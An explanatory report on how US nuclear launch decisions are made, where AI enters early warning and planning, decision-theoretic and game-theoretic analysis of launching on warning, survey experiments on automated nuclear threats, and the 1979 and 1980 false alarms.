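# Human judgement and machine speed in nuclear crises: how decision-makers can be trained and kept in control

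## How a nuclear launch decision is made and where AI enters it

Nuclear command and control consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications a state uses to detect an attack, decide on nuclear use and transmit its orders. Military writers usually call it NC3, short for nuclear command, control and communications. The American version is partly old and includes 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). In a missile attack, these systems have to get a warning to one person and send that person's decision to the forces within about half an hour.

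That person may have only a few minutes to decide, and AI tools are entering the systems that detect, interpret and plan around a warning. Nobody has observed a nuclear crisis in which modern AI was used, so there is no direct evidence about what training, procedures and institutions would keep human judgement effective in those minutes. The indirect evidence comes from past false alarms, fast weapons already in use, experiments and wargames (simulated conflicts in which players make the decisions). Judging how far this evidence applies requires knowing the real sequence of a launch decision, and the American one is the easiest for outsiders to follow step by step.

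The US president can order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent, a power known as sole authority. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces this rule to a 1948 National Security Council paper. According to the Congressional Research Service, neither Congress nor the generals can overrule the order. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the research service's analysts think doubts about legality are more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, said the system is "designed for speed and decisiveness. It's not designed to debate the decision."

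### From detection to launch

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out the decision sequence minute by minute for a Russian missile attack. The figures are an informed reconstruction by Blair, a former missile launch officer, not an official schedule.

| Minutes after Russian launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites detect the hot exhaust plume and pass the data to warning teams |
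| 4 | Warning teams report their confidence in a nuclear missile threat: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | At medium or high confidence, officers notify the president and dial in the advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight and warning teams confirm the attack |
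| 10–17 | The president hears updates, may consult others, and deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon's command centre formats and transmits the order |
| 20–22 | Crews check the order, then target and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode on US territory |
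| 35–40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The first ten minutes are spent on early warning, which uses satellites, radars and analysts to detect launches and judge whether they are an attack. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides this work into four steps. Sensors report an event, analysts combine the report with intelligence, warning staff check its validity by voice with the sensor sites, and a commander assesses how likely it is that an attack is in progress. For North America, the head of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian aerospace defence command, makes that last assessment, so what reaches the president is already partly a human opinion about what the sensor data mean.

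The Pentagon wants that opinion to rest on two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, which it calls dual phenomenology. An infrared satellite detects heat, while a radar detects the echo of its own radio pulse, so an error in one is unlikely to occur in the other. For example, sunlight reflecting into a satellite's sensor may resemble a rocket plume, but it produces no radar track of a missile crossing the Arctic. The satellites respond within a minute, but the radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can't detect a missile until it comes within range, which on Blair's figures takes ten minutes or more. By then the president's briefing has started. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study by a former Pentagon space adviser, suggests that satellite indications alone might be enough to wake the president, and Knight-Boyle points out that a president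 could order a launch before the radars had provided any information.

In interviews with Knight-Boyle, General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, and Greg Weaver, a former senior planner on the Joint Staff, described a formal procedure for the conference call. Specialists first try to confirm the warning, then more senior people join, and the president joins last. In a massive surprise attack, the duty officers would probably connect the president at once. According to Blair, senior advisers had sometimes failed to join in time, both in exercises and in real events, and those who did join would only listen unless the president asked for their views.

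A military aide follows the president everywhere with a briefcase, the "football", which holds prepared strike options that lawyers have already reviewed. Jimmy Carter complained that the original plans were too dense to use in a hurry, and planners reduced them to a short list that a former aide compared to a breakfast menu. The president can also wait until the attack lands, or ask for an option that is not on the list. Planners can prepare a small new strike fairly quickly, but a large one with new objectives would take longer than a crisis allows. Public knowledge has gaps even on basic points, such as whether the briefcase contains communications equipment. Knight-Boyle and Brookings' *Reference Sheet on Nuclear Command and Control* both say it does, while the Arms Control Association's *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* says it holds plans but no communications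 equipment.

To give the order, the president proves their identity by reading a code from a card called the "biscuit". The Pentagon's command centre then turns the president's choice into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it could send within a minute. Launch crews compare the codes in the message with those in their own safes. A squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers each, and votes from two crews are enough to launch the missiles even if the other three refuse. Nobody can recall or disarm the missiles in flight. These checks guard well against a forged or unauthorised order, but no step after the president's choice rechecks whether the warning was true.

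### How many minutes the president has

The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from the risk to missiles in silos. An attacker knows where the silos are, and any missiles still inside when the warheads arrive may be lost. Launch on warning means firing nuclear weapons after sensors report an attack but before any warhead has exploded. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, calls this "launch under attack", while Hays uses that phrase for waiting to launch until the first detonations. Hays also notes that the United States deliberately leaves unclear which of these it would do.

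In Blair's table of the half hour, ten minutes pass before the president has heard a full briefing, and transmission, checks and the firing of the silo missiles take about another ten at the end. That leaves roughly seven minutes, which overlap with the radar confirmation. The Congressional Research Service reports analysts' estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Lewis allows two or three minutes at best for weighing alternatives, and Ronald Reagan wrote of having six. The figures probably differ because some include the briefing in the time for deciding and others count only the thinking after it. None of them is a measurement, because no president has ever made this decision during a real incoming attack.

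A missile from a submarine near the American coast might arrive in half the time, or 15 minutes. Blair's sequence needs 22 minutes before the first US missile leaves its silo, so the US would have to give up the deliberation, the radar confirmation, or the aim of firing before impact.

Decision time is therefore the minutes left to the person with authority between a credible warning and the last moment at which a given option is still available, and it differs between options. For silo missiles, that last moment comes about seventeen to twenty minutes after a Russian launch. Submarines at sea can fire after the attack has landed, as they do in Blair's timeline. Lewis's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the launch procedure at twelve minutes for submarines and two for silos. Defenders of prompt launch options, whose case the Congressional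 Research Service also reports, stress this freedom to wait and doubt that any president would read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. Critics reply that a system with a prompt option, a short menu and little time pushes a president towards using the prompt option. Waiting also carries a risk, because the attack could damage the command system.

### People and machines in the sequence

A machine can have more or less freedom in a sequence like this. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person authorises it. For example, a targeted and unlocked missile stays in its silo until officers turn their keys. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. A ship's defensive gun in automatic mode, for instance, will fire at an incoming missile unless a sailor intervenes. A decision-support system only gives a person assessments, forecasts or recommended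 actions, and that person decides what to do. An example would be software that marks a new heat source as a probable missile or a probable wildfire, for a warning officer to accept or reject.

Leaving the choice to a person does not guarantee a good choice. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, either by following wrong advice or by missing what the machine did not flag. For example, software might mark a wildfire as a missile, and an officer might pass the warning up the chain even though the radar that should confirm it shows nothing. Algorithm aversion is the reverse error, rejecting a machine's advice although it is correct or more reliable than one's own judgement. Embarrassed by the false alarm, the same officer might dismiss the next alert even though it is real. Ideally, officers would have calibrated trust, relying on the machine more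 or less according to its actual accuracy in the situation at hand. American policy promises a human in the loop for nuclear use, which means that a person must authorise any launch, but it does not determine how much that person's judgement contributes to the decision.

### What AI does in the chain in 2026

Hays traces automation in nuclear warning to the 1950s, when the SAGE air defence network used large computers to process radar data, and to the early missile-warning radars, which relied on automatic filtering because unaided operators could not distinguish missiles from radar clutter. By the 1970s, satellites were detecting rocket plumes by their infrared signature.

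Whether AI is already part of the system largely depends on whether rule-based software counts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, some of them from government. It reports that rule-based AI, in which programmers write the rules, is already in use at several points in US nuclear forces, for instance to combine early-warning data from several command centres. It describes US exploration of machine learning as likely and US interest in generative AI as unclear. A few months later, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), by the retired Air Force lieutenant general Shanahan, found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The two accounts are consistent if Shanahan means systems that learn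 from data and the workshop also counted older software, which seems the most likely reading. Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (November 2026) still described the early-warning systems as semi-automated, with human operators interpreting the information and assessing the threat.

Machine learning is nearest to use in missile tracking. Agahi reports that in 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force to identify missiles by their speed, shape and altitude, and so reduce false tracks. The Missile Defense Agency has experimented with algorithms that pick out missile trajectories in cluttered surroundings. Intelligence fusion is at an earlier stage. Agahi describes a plan to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence to find connections that analysts might miss, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*,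 reported in September that the Pentagon was still seeking tools to do this. A request to industry is evidence that the military wants such tools, but not that they work or that a warning centre has them.

Maintenance is the use of AI that worries specialists least. According to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI to help manage its aging nuclear missiles*, from August 2026, the Air Force would like a single AI interface to the maintenance data for its Minuteman III missiles, which is now spread across about 60 disconnected systems. This too is still only a goal, though a modest one, and people can check the output without time pressure.

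The public record on AI for planning and advice to the president consists of intentions and proposals. Strategic Command says it will use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop. According to Hays, the United States had made no explicit policy decision as of January 2026 to put AI at the critical decision points. The proposed uses include modelling how a crisis might escalate, simulating an adversary's reaction to a given move, rerouting communications under attack, and spotting faulty sensors before they cause an alarm. In June, Scharre and Depp (2026) judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work elsewhere in the department, though some progress continued in areas such as the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems.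 Much of the American system is also too old to support AI in operation, according to the Federation of American Scientists' workshop.

AI could still shape a president's understanding of a crisis. Scharre and Depp note that the Pentagon used AI to support intelligence analysis and planning in its recent operations in Iran. Shanahan worries most that assessments from such conventional systems will enter nuclear deliberations without a label, so that the people deciding do not know a model helped shape what they are reading. How often this already happens is a matter of conjecture. But it can happen without anyone deciding to automate any part of the nuclear system, so it seems the most plausible way for modern AI to influence a launch decision soon. Much less information is available about the other nuclear-armed states than about the United States.

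### Saving time and compressing it

The usual argument for AI in this chain is that faster processing leaves people more time to think, and Blair's timeline gives some idea of how much. Software could shorten the three minutes between detection and the first assessment, some of the five minutes spent assembling the conference, and perhaps part of the briefing. It cannot change the missile's flight time or make a radar detect a missile that is still out of range. If software saved three minutes in total, deliberation would begin at minute seven, and the president would have ten minutes instead of the seven in Blair's timeline.

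That is a proportionally large gain, but all of it would come before the radars report, when the president knows least. The extra minutes would help a president who used them to ask questions and wait for the second sensor, but a president who decided sooner because the briefing came sooner would be worse off than with no AI at all. Hays makes a somewhat different case for AI, which does not depend on speed alone: if AI made the warning data clearer and more certain, there would be room for a longer conference with more people. That argument seems stronger, provided the added certainty is real and the software has not merely hidden the doubt.

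Several things could cancel the time gained. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop worried that AI analyses would encourage quicker decisions and speed up a conflict, shortening the decision window they were meant to lengthen. Hays warns that automation may move the process along faster than sensors can corroborate a first alarm. Adversaries can use computers too, and if their faster planning and forces shorten the warning by three minutes, saving three minutes in Washington brings no benefit. Shanahan describes a worse case, in which AI lets one state continuously track another's submarines and mobile launchers. The tracked state could no longer count on having weapons left after an attack, and would have more reason to strike first. Even a mistaken suspicion that a rival has automated its launches can have some of this effect, because the suspicious government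 may plan for the worst.

Overall, Shanahan judges that the risks of much faster nuclear decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Nobody has tested this claim or its opposite. The workshop's participants knew of no American process or metrics for assessing proposals to expand the use of AI in nuclear command, or for comparing them with ways of gaining decision time without AI.

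## What decision theory and game theory say about waiting

Extra minutes help a president only if something can happen in them that would change the decision. Decision theory offers a way to work out when that is so, based on how likely an attack was before the alarm, how reliable the alarm is, and how the harm of waiting during a real attack compares with the harm of launching on a false alarm. Nobody knows these quantities for a real crisis, so the example that follows uses illustrative round numbers, mainly to show which quantities matter most.

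### What one alarm proves

Suppose a sensor detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 1 of every 1,000 comparable periods without an attack, and that the starting probability of an attack in calm times, which statisticians call the prior, is 1 in 10,000 per period. Ten million calm periods would contain 1,000 attacks, and the sensor would catch 990 of them. The other periods would produce about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore mean only about a 9% chance of attack, because false alarms, though rare, are more common than attacks.

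In a crisis, the prior probability of an attack might be 1 in 100. The same alarm would then raise the probability to 91%.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. An alarm is 990 times as likely during an attack as at other times (99% divided by 0.1%), so it multiplies the odds of attack by 990. If a working sensor gives no alarm, the odds fall to about a hundredth of what they were, because the sensor misses only 1 attack in 100. A second sensor of the same quality changes the odds again by the same factors, provided its errors are independent of the first one's.

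| Evidence (illustrative) | Calm: prior of 1 in 10,000 | Crisis: prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| First sensor gives an alarm | 9% | 91% |
| First gives an alarm, independent second stays silent | 0.1% | 9% |
| Both give an alarm | 99% | 99.99% |

In the crisis column, a president with only a satellite alarm faces a 91% chance that the attack is real. Once the radars have had time to detect any missiles, that chance will either rise to near certainty or fall to 9%, and it would fall about one time in ten. Waiting for the radars lets the president learn which it is before deciding whether to launch.

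### Whether a second source is independent

The jump from 9% to 99% depends heavily on the satellite's and radar's false alarms being independent. Suppose that one in a hundred of the satellite's false alarms coincided with a false alarm from the radar through a shared cause, such as a fault in the computer that handles both. Two alarms in calm times would then mean a 91% chance of attack instead of 99%. If one in ten did, the chance would be about 50%.

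At the extreme, the second source is only another reading of the first one's data, and the probability stays at 9%. If sunlight on a cloud looks like a rocket plume in the satellite image, a second program trained on similar images will probably call it a plume too. An AI that reanalyses existing sensor data therefore adds little confirmation, however confident its output. A president who hears that the satellite, the fusion software and an AI assistant all agree may mistake one piece of evidence for three.

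Re-reading can still help if the new software is better at telling plumes from sunlight. If it cut false alarms from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 without missing more attacks, a single alarm in calm times would mean about a 50% chance of attack. That would be a large gain, but it would improve the first sensor rather than add a second. Nor can software remove an error when the data look exactly like an attack. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, gives the example of the training tape that ended up in a live American warning computer in 1979. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have judged that attack real, because a realistic tape supplies the same data as a real attack. Only someone who could look beyond the sensor data could tell the difference.

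The most convincing second source of evidence comes too late for the missile silos. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* describes pairing infrared satellites with detectors for the flash, electromagnetic pulse and radiation of a nuclear explosion. A flash at the end of a missile's infrared track would leave almost no doubt, but the warhead would already have exploded. How much proof a president can wait for therefore depends on what would be lost by waiting.

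### The launch threshold

Let p be the probability that the attack is real. Let L be the extra loss from waiting if it is real, compared with launching at once, and let W be the extra loss from launching if the alarm is false, compared with waiting. The expected loss from waiting is p × L, and the expected loss from launching is (1 − p) × W. Launching is the better choice only when the first is larger than the second, which means

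p / (1 − p) > W / L.

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the same rule in a footnote in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The odds that an attack is real must exceed the harm from attacking by mistake divided by the harm from mistakenly failing to attack. If W is 100 times L, the odds must be better than 100 to 1, so p must exceed about 99%. A single alarm in a crisis gives odds of only 10 to 1, and even two independent alarms in calm times give 98 to 1. The second case falls just short only because of the round numbers chosen, but it shows how strong the evidence must be when a mistaken launch counts as much worse than a late one.

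L is the loss that a prompt launch would prevent: the missiles in the silos, whatever damage they could do to weapons the enemy has held back, and perhaps the ability to respond at all if the attack would cut off the leadership. It excludes the cities that the attack destroys, because launching can't stop missiles already in flight. Survivable forces make L smaller. If submarines that could retaliate after an attack made L ten times smaller, W would be 1,000 times L and the threshold would rise to 99.9%. If L were ten times larger, because most of the force sat in vulnerable silos, the threshold would fall to 91%, and a single alarm in a crisis already makes an attack that likely. If an attack could not weaken the response at all, L would be zero and no alarm would justify launching before impact.

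*The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960), a RAND Corporation paper, defined a state's "critical risk" as the probability of being attacked above which striking first looks better than waiting. It equals the value of peace minus the value of striking first, divided by the value of peace minus the value of being struck. For example, if peace scores 100, being struck scores 0 and striking first scores 20, the critical risk is 80%. If the opponent's forces are so exposed that striking first scores 80, the critical risk is only 20%, and a fairly weak suspicion of attack would be enough to make striking first look better.

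Ellsberg applied this to a proposal to put fixed, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The missiles would have made an American first strike much more damaging. But a surprise attack could have destroyed them on the ground, so they would hardly have worsened the result of a Soviet first strike for the Soviet Union. Both sides would therefore have had more reason to shoot early. Submarines and hardened missiles have the opposite effect. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a model in which a first strike is also more attractive when it is more likely to succeed. Leaving aside the cost of mounting it, a strike with a 90% chance of disarming the victim is worthwhile if the prize is worth more than a ninth of the damage from a failed strike. With a 10% chance, the prize must be worth more than nine times that damage.

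AI could change L even if the warning system stayed the same. Lin shares Shanahan's worry that AI may make submarines much easier to find, as do Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) in *Against racing to AGI*. If a government came to believe this, its L would rise, and its leader would have reason to launch on weaker evidence. Lin concludes that nobody can judge the risk of AI in nuclear command separately from the forces it serves. For instance, a false alarm would be less dangerous without silo missiles.

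### Who sets the prior, and whether the losses compare

In the example, moving from calm to crisis raised the probability that an alarm was real from 9% to 91%, so whoever supplies the prior strongly influences the result. There is little to base that prior on. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* calls such probabilities "fuzzy" because there may be so little evidence behind them. The calm figure is probably too high, since it assumes one real attack for every ten false alarms, and so far there have been many false alarms and no nuclear missile attack. For a crisis, there are hardly any past cases to count, so the prior becomes somebody's opinion.

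The American warning system has used such opinions in a questionable way. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, in their *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to a study of accidental war, quote Blair's account of how NORAD assessed warnings. It gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence. Political tension could therefore take the place of a second sensor. In the worked example, tension raises the prior, and a single alarm then gives a 91% probability of attack. Treating the tension as a radar detection would give 99%. In a crisis, NORAD might also count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, for fear of sabotage. That isn't absurd, but a broken radar could then raise the estimated probability of attack, while a working radar that detects nothing would lower it.

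Analysts have also described a looser standard of proof in crises. The main study, *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2013), assumes that the United States and Russia require warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm times and only one in a crisis. Some loosening makes sense when an attack is already more likely. But in the example, the probability of an attack is still lower after one alarm in a crisis (91%) than after two in calm times (99%). The looser rule gives leaders more time to decide. For an attack on the United States with land-based missiles, the study's best guess is about 20 minutes with one sensor and 15 with two. For a submarine attack, it is about three minutes with one and practically none with two. The figures for land-based missiles are longer than Blair's seven minutes, probably because they start when the evidence meets the standard, before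 anyone has briefed the president. The study calls the two-sensor rule "launch under attack" and the one-sensor rule "launch on warning". Marsh's *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, an earlier model on which the study drew, found accidental war "not very probable" under launch under attack and significantly more likely under launch on warning.

Barrett and colleagues put the average yearly probability of a mistaken US or Russian launch at about 2%, with a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. The width of that range is more informative than the average. They found no past cases from which to estimate the chance that leaders would launch in response to a top-level false alarm during a crisis, so they treated every value from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

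Having a computer estimate the prior doesn't solve this. In the 1980s the Soviet Union used a program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), operators fed VRYAN selected data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, and its biased output contributed to the Soviet war scare of 1983. A modern system could fail less visibly. If an AI used the satellite alarm to raise its estimate of hostile intent, and officers then combined that estimate with the same alarm, they would count the alarm twice.

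The losses are even harder to estimate than the prior. Ellsberg's method assumes that a leader has consistent preferences between gambles over peace, striking first and being struck, but no leader has ever revealed such preferences through actual choices. Two advisers could agree on every sensor reading and still differ by a factor of a thousand on W/L. It may help to ask what someone would have to believe about the losses to launch. On the numbers above, launching on a single alarm in a crisis makes sense only if starting a nuclear war by mistake is less than ten times as bad as responding late to a real attack. That belief is very hard to defend for a country whose submarines can still respond.

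A more serious objection is that the rule treats each alarm as a separate choice, when the policy also affects whether an enemy attacks. An enemy that knew a president would always wait might be more tempted to attack the silos, so readiness to launch on warning could lower the prior probability of an attack. This is a reasonable argument for keeping that option and letting an enemy worry about it. But it doesn't make any particular alarm more likely to be true, so a president could keep the option and still be right to wait.

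### Reciprocal fear and the race for speed

The calculation so far has treated the enemy's intentions as fixed, but the enemy is making the same calculation. Schelling's *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a RAND paper that became a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*, illustrates the problem with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he fears the other is about to, and each knows the other has the same fear.

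Schelling asked whether this spiral could trap rational people, and his first answer was no. In his model, each player has a known chance of attacking through irrationality or error. Peace is worth 1 to each side, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and simultaneous attack 0. If each side has a 20% chance of attacking in this way, holding back is worth 0.64 on average and attacking 0.4, so both hold back. If the chance is 80%, attacking is worth 0.1 and holding back 0.04, so both attack. Fear is either enough on its own to cause an attack or has no effect. It doesn't build on itself, as long as the players are calm and know each other's risk of error.

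The spiral appears once the players rely on imperfect warning systems. A warning system can miss an attack or report one that isn't there, and for a given budget, reducing one error increases the other. A state that grows more afraid of attack will tell its officers to accept weaker evidence. That makes it more likely to launch by mistake, which gives its rival good reason to be more afraid and loosen its own standard. Both end up with more sensitive systems and a higher chance of war than either wants. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side's best choice, taken separately, leaves both worse off than if both had chosen otherwise.

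Schelling also found that some technical improvements, which he called "perverse", could lead a state to choose a setting with more false alarms, even though they allow fewer at the same rate of detection. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that its AI early-warning software improves the trade-off between detection and false alarms, and the risk of mistaken war could still rise, depending on how the buyer uses the improvement.

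A race for speed can work in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that two rivals each have seven minutes to decide. Faster computing would give a state three more minutes by speeding up its warning and briefing, but would take four minutes from its rival by speeding up the state's attack planning and weapons.

| Minutes to decide (A, B) | B keeps its old system | B speeds up |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its old system | 7, 7 | 3, 10 |
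| A speeds up | 10, 3 | 6, 6 |

A and B each gain three minutes by speeding up, whatever the other does. But speeding up also takes four minutes from the rival, so if both do it, each has six minutes instead of seven. If it took only two minutes from the rival, each would have eight and both would be better off. Software that gets advisers onto a conference call sooner takes no time from the rival, but software that prepares strikes faster, or weapons that reach their targets with less warning, may take a lot.

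There are some grounds for expecting one state's AI to leave its rivals less time to decide. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that hypersonic glide weapons can use AI to steer around sensors and get much closer before anyone detects them. It estimates that this cuts the time for a decision from 15 to 30 minutes to less than 10. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also predicts that an AI race will leave less time for decisions in a crisis. These are arguments and estimates, and nobody has measured how many minutes a state's AI takes from its rivals.

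Governments might agree to slow down, but they would have trouble checking that the other side had done so. Schelling noted that the sensitivity of a warning system depends largely on its officers' instructions, which outsiders can't see. Similarly, Lin notes that an inspector of AI systems can't tell what a computer does without seeing the code it is actually running, and its owner could easily disguise the purpose of that code. Schelling suggested making changes that a rival can observe instead. A state might reduce its own ability to attack by surprise, or even pay to improve its rival's warning system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because they can't do business until both have one.

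### Automated threats

Schelling also supplied the main idea on the other side of the argument, which is that a state can make a nuclear threat more believable by giving up some control over what happens next. In a crisis between nuclear powers, such a threat is otherwise hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. The standard comparison is the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other knows that the only way to avoid a crash is to swerve.

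Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system could serve the same purpose, since a computer will carry out a suicidal launch unless someone programs it not to. They tested the idea with three survey experiments. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against Britain and other European NATO members if NATO attacks the invading forces with missiles or strike aircraft. In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, AI would launch automatically if Russian early warning detected NATO missiles or aircraft on their way. In both versions, respondents read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order.

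| Survey | Sample | Perceived chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons | Willingness to defy the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 800 UK adults | 12 percentage points higher with automation | Lower: 20% strongly opposed defying the automated threat, against 11% for the other |
| February 2024 | About 1,060 UK adults | Higher with automation | No significant difference |
| October 2024 | 117 UK Members of Parliament | About 39% in both versions | 9 points lower with automation |

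The second survey dropped a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. Each MP read both versions, in random order, which gives a small sample more statistical power.

The results support the theory only in part. Automation made the threat more believable to the public, but not to the MPs, who are more like the people a Russian leader would need to frighten. The MPs still became less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a machine was involved, and so wanted to avoid the worst case, or may have thought backing down would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are possible, but the experiment didn't test them. In their later commentary, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), they say automated threats were more credible and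 made respondents more willing to back down, but they don't mention that the MPs found the threats no more credible.

The surveys also didn't test whether a government would believe the threat. Throwing out the steering wheel works because the other driver sees it go. Respondents were told as fact that the automated system was on, but a real government would have to guess whether that was true and whether Putin could still switch the system off. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubts could weaken the threat, though they think even partial belief might be enough. Survey respondents may also choose differently from leaders with an ally under attack. Even in the first survey, 42% to 47% supported defying the threat.

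A believable threat can still be dangerous. In the game of chicken, if both drivers throw out their steering wheels, they crash. In the first survey, automation raised the perceived chance of an accidental nuclear launch by more than 13 percentage points, though Schwartz and Horowitz note that this fear may help the threat to work. In the worked example, a machine that launched on a single alarm would be wrong one time in eleven during a crisis and ten times in eleven in calm times. Schwartz and Horowitz say that their findings are no reason for states to adopt such systems.

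Some people also support automation for defensive reasons. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who want the United States to build a system that would guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the leadership. Such a guarantee would reduce L in the threshold and let a president wait. But crewed submarines already provide much of this assurance, without a machine that might launch by mistake.

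AI Frontiers doubts that any leader would give up the most important decision of their life to a machine, and expects authoritarian leaders to be the least willing. That seems right for leaders who feel secure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is less confident about weaker states that are losing ground, and cites the Soviet Union's partly automated Perimeter system as a precedent. The temptation to delegate the decision would probably be strongest for a government that expected a first strike to destroy most of its weapons. Such a government already has a large L, and so has reason to launch on weak evidence.

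## What past false alarms show about human judgement

Officers have several times had only minutes to judge a live system's warning of nuclear attack. Four of these false alarms left enough evidence to trace what people checked and why they doubted the warning. The evidence for the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 includes secret memos from the days and weeks afterwards. The evidence for the Soviet alarm of 1983 and the Russian one of 1995 is mostly later interviews and press accounts, so the details are less certain.

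### November 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon's command centre showed a mass Soviet attack (1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count). The data came from a simulated attack that NORAD was using to test its computers. Wright (2015) notes in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* that the pattern on the screens was unmistakably an all-out attack.

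*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), a White House file, contains Defense Secretary Harold Brown's explanation to President Carter. Within a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed that data directly from the sensors didn't match the warning. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites showed no launches and the radars had detected none of the 200 or more submarine missiles on NORAD's display. The Pentagon's duty officers called a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers and is one level below the conference that includes the president. Brown wrote that the participants identified the alarm as false in less than six minutes. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes, perhaps because it counts from the first appearance of the data to NORAD's formal assessment.

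By then, ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft had taken off, the aircraft without him on board. Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces also reacted. Brown told Carter in a memo that they did not go on higher alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) says that missile crews were on the highest alert and bomber crews were boarding their planes, and Kimball (2019) also describes a full alert. The memo probably deserves more weight because Brown wrote it in secret within two weeks of the alarm, though he also had an interest in reassuring the president.

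No one told Carter about the alarm while it was happening. According to the Office of the Historian's *National Security Policy*, he wrote on Brown's memo that the alarm "should have been reported to me immediately", and a White House official complained that no one could work out from the memo what had happened. Newspapers blamed a technician for loading the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion. It says that the test data had somehow moved into the live display and that NORAD could never reproduce the fault. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of money.

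These details weaken Lin's argument that an AI combining all the sensor data would have classified this attack as real. The sensors' readings were correct throughout, and the false data entered the system at a later stage. Software that compared those readings with NORAD's display could have found the contradiction, as the officers did, but not if it received only NORAD's processed data.

### June 1980: a faulty chip

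NORAD constantly tested its lines to the other command centres by sending a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes how a faulty chip began randomly replacing some of those zeros with 2s. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route and never showed the error.

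The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, gives the timing. Early on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screen showed two submarine-launched missiles, then 200. Its staff called NORAD, which had no sign of any launch. Less than two minutes after the first display, the duty controller still ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines, because his instructions required this on any indication of attack. Six minutes after the first display, his screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing until the twelfth minute, when it showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, followed by 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

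Air Force staff told the senators' investigators that every command centre had recognised the data as false within minutes. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different centres were receiving data on different attacks. Yet the alarm lasted 32 minutes, about as long as a missile takes to arrive from Russia. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the conference set off standard precautions, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off even though NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack.

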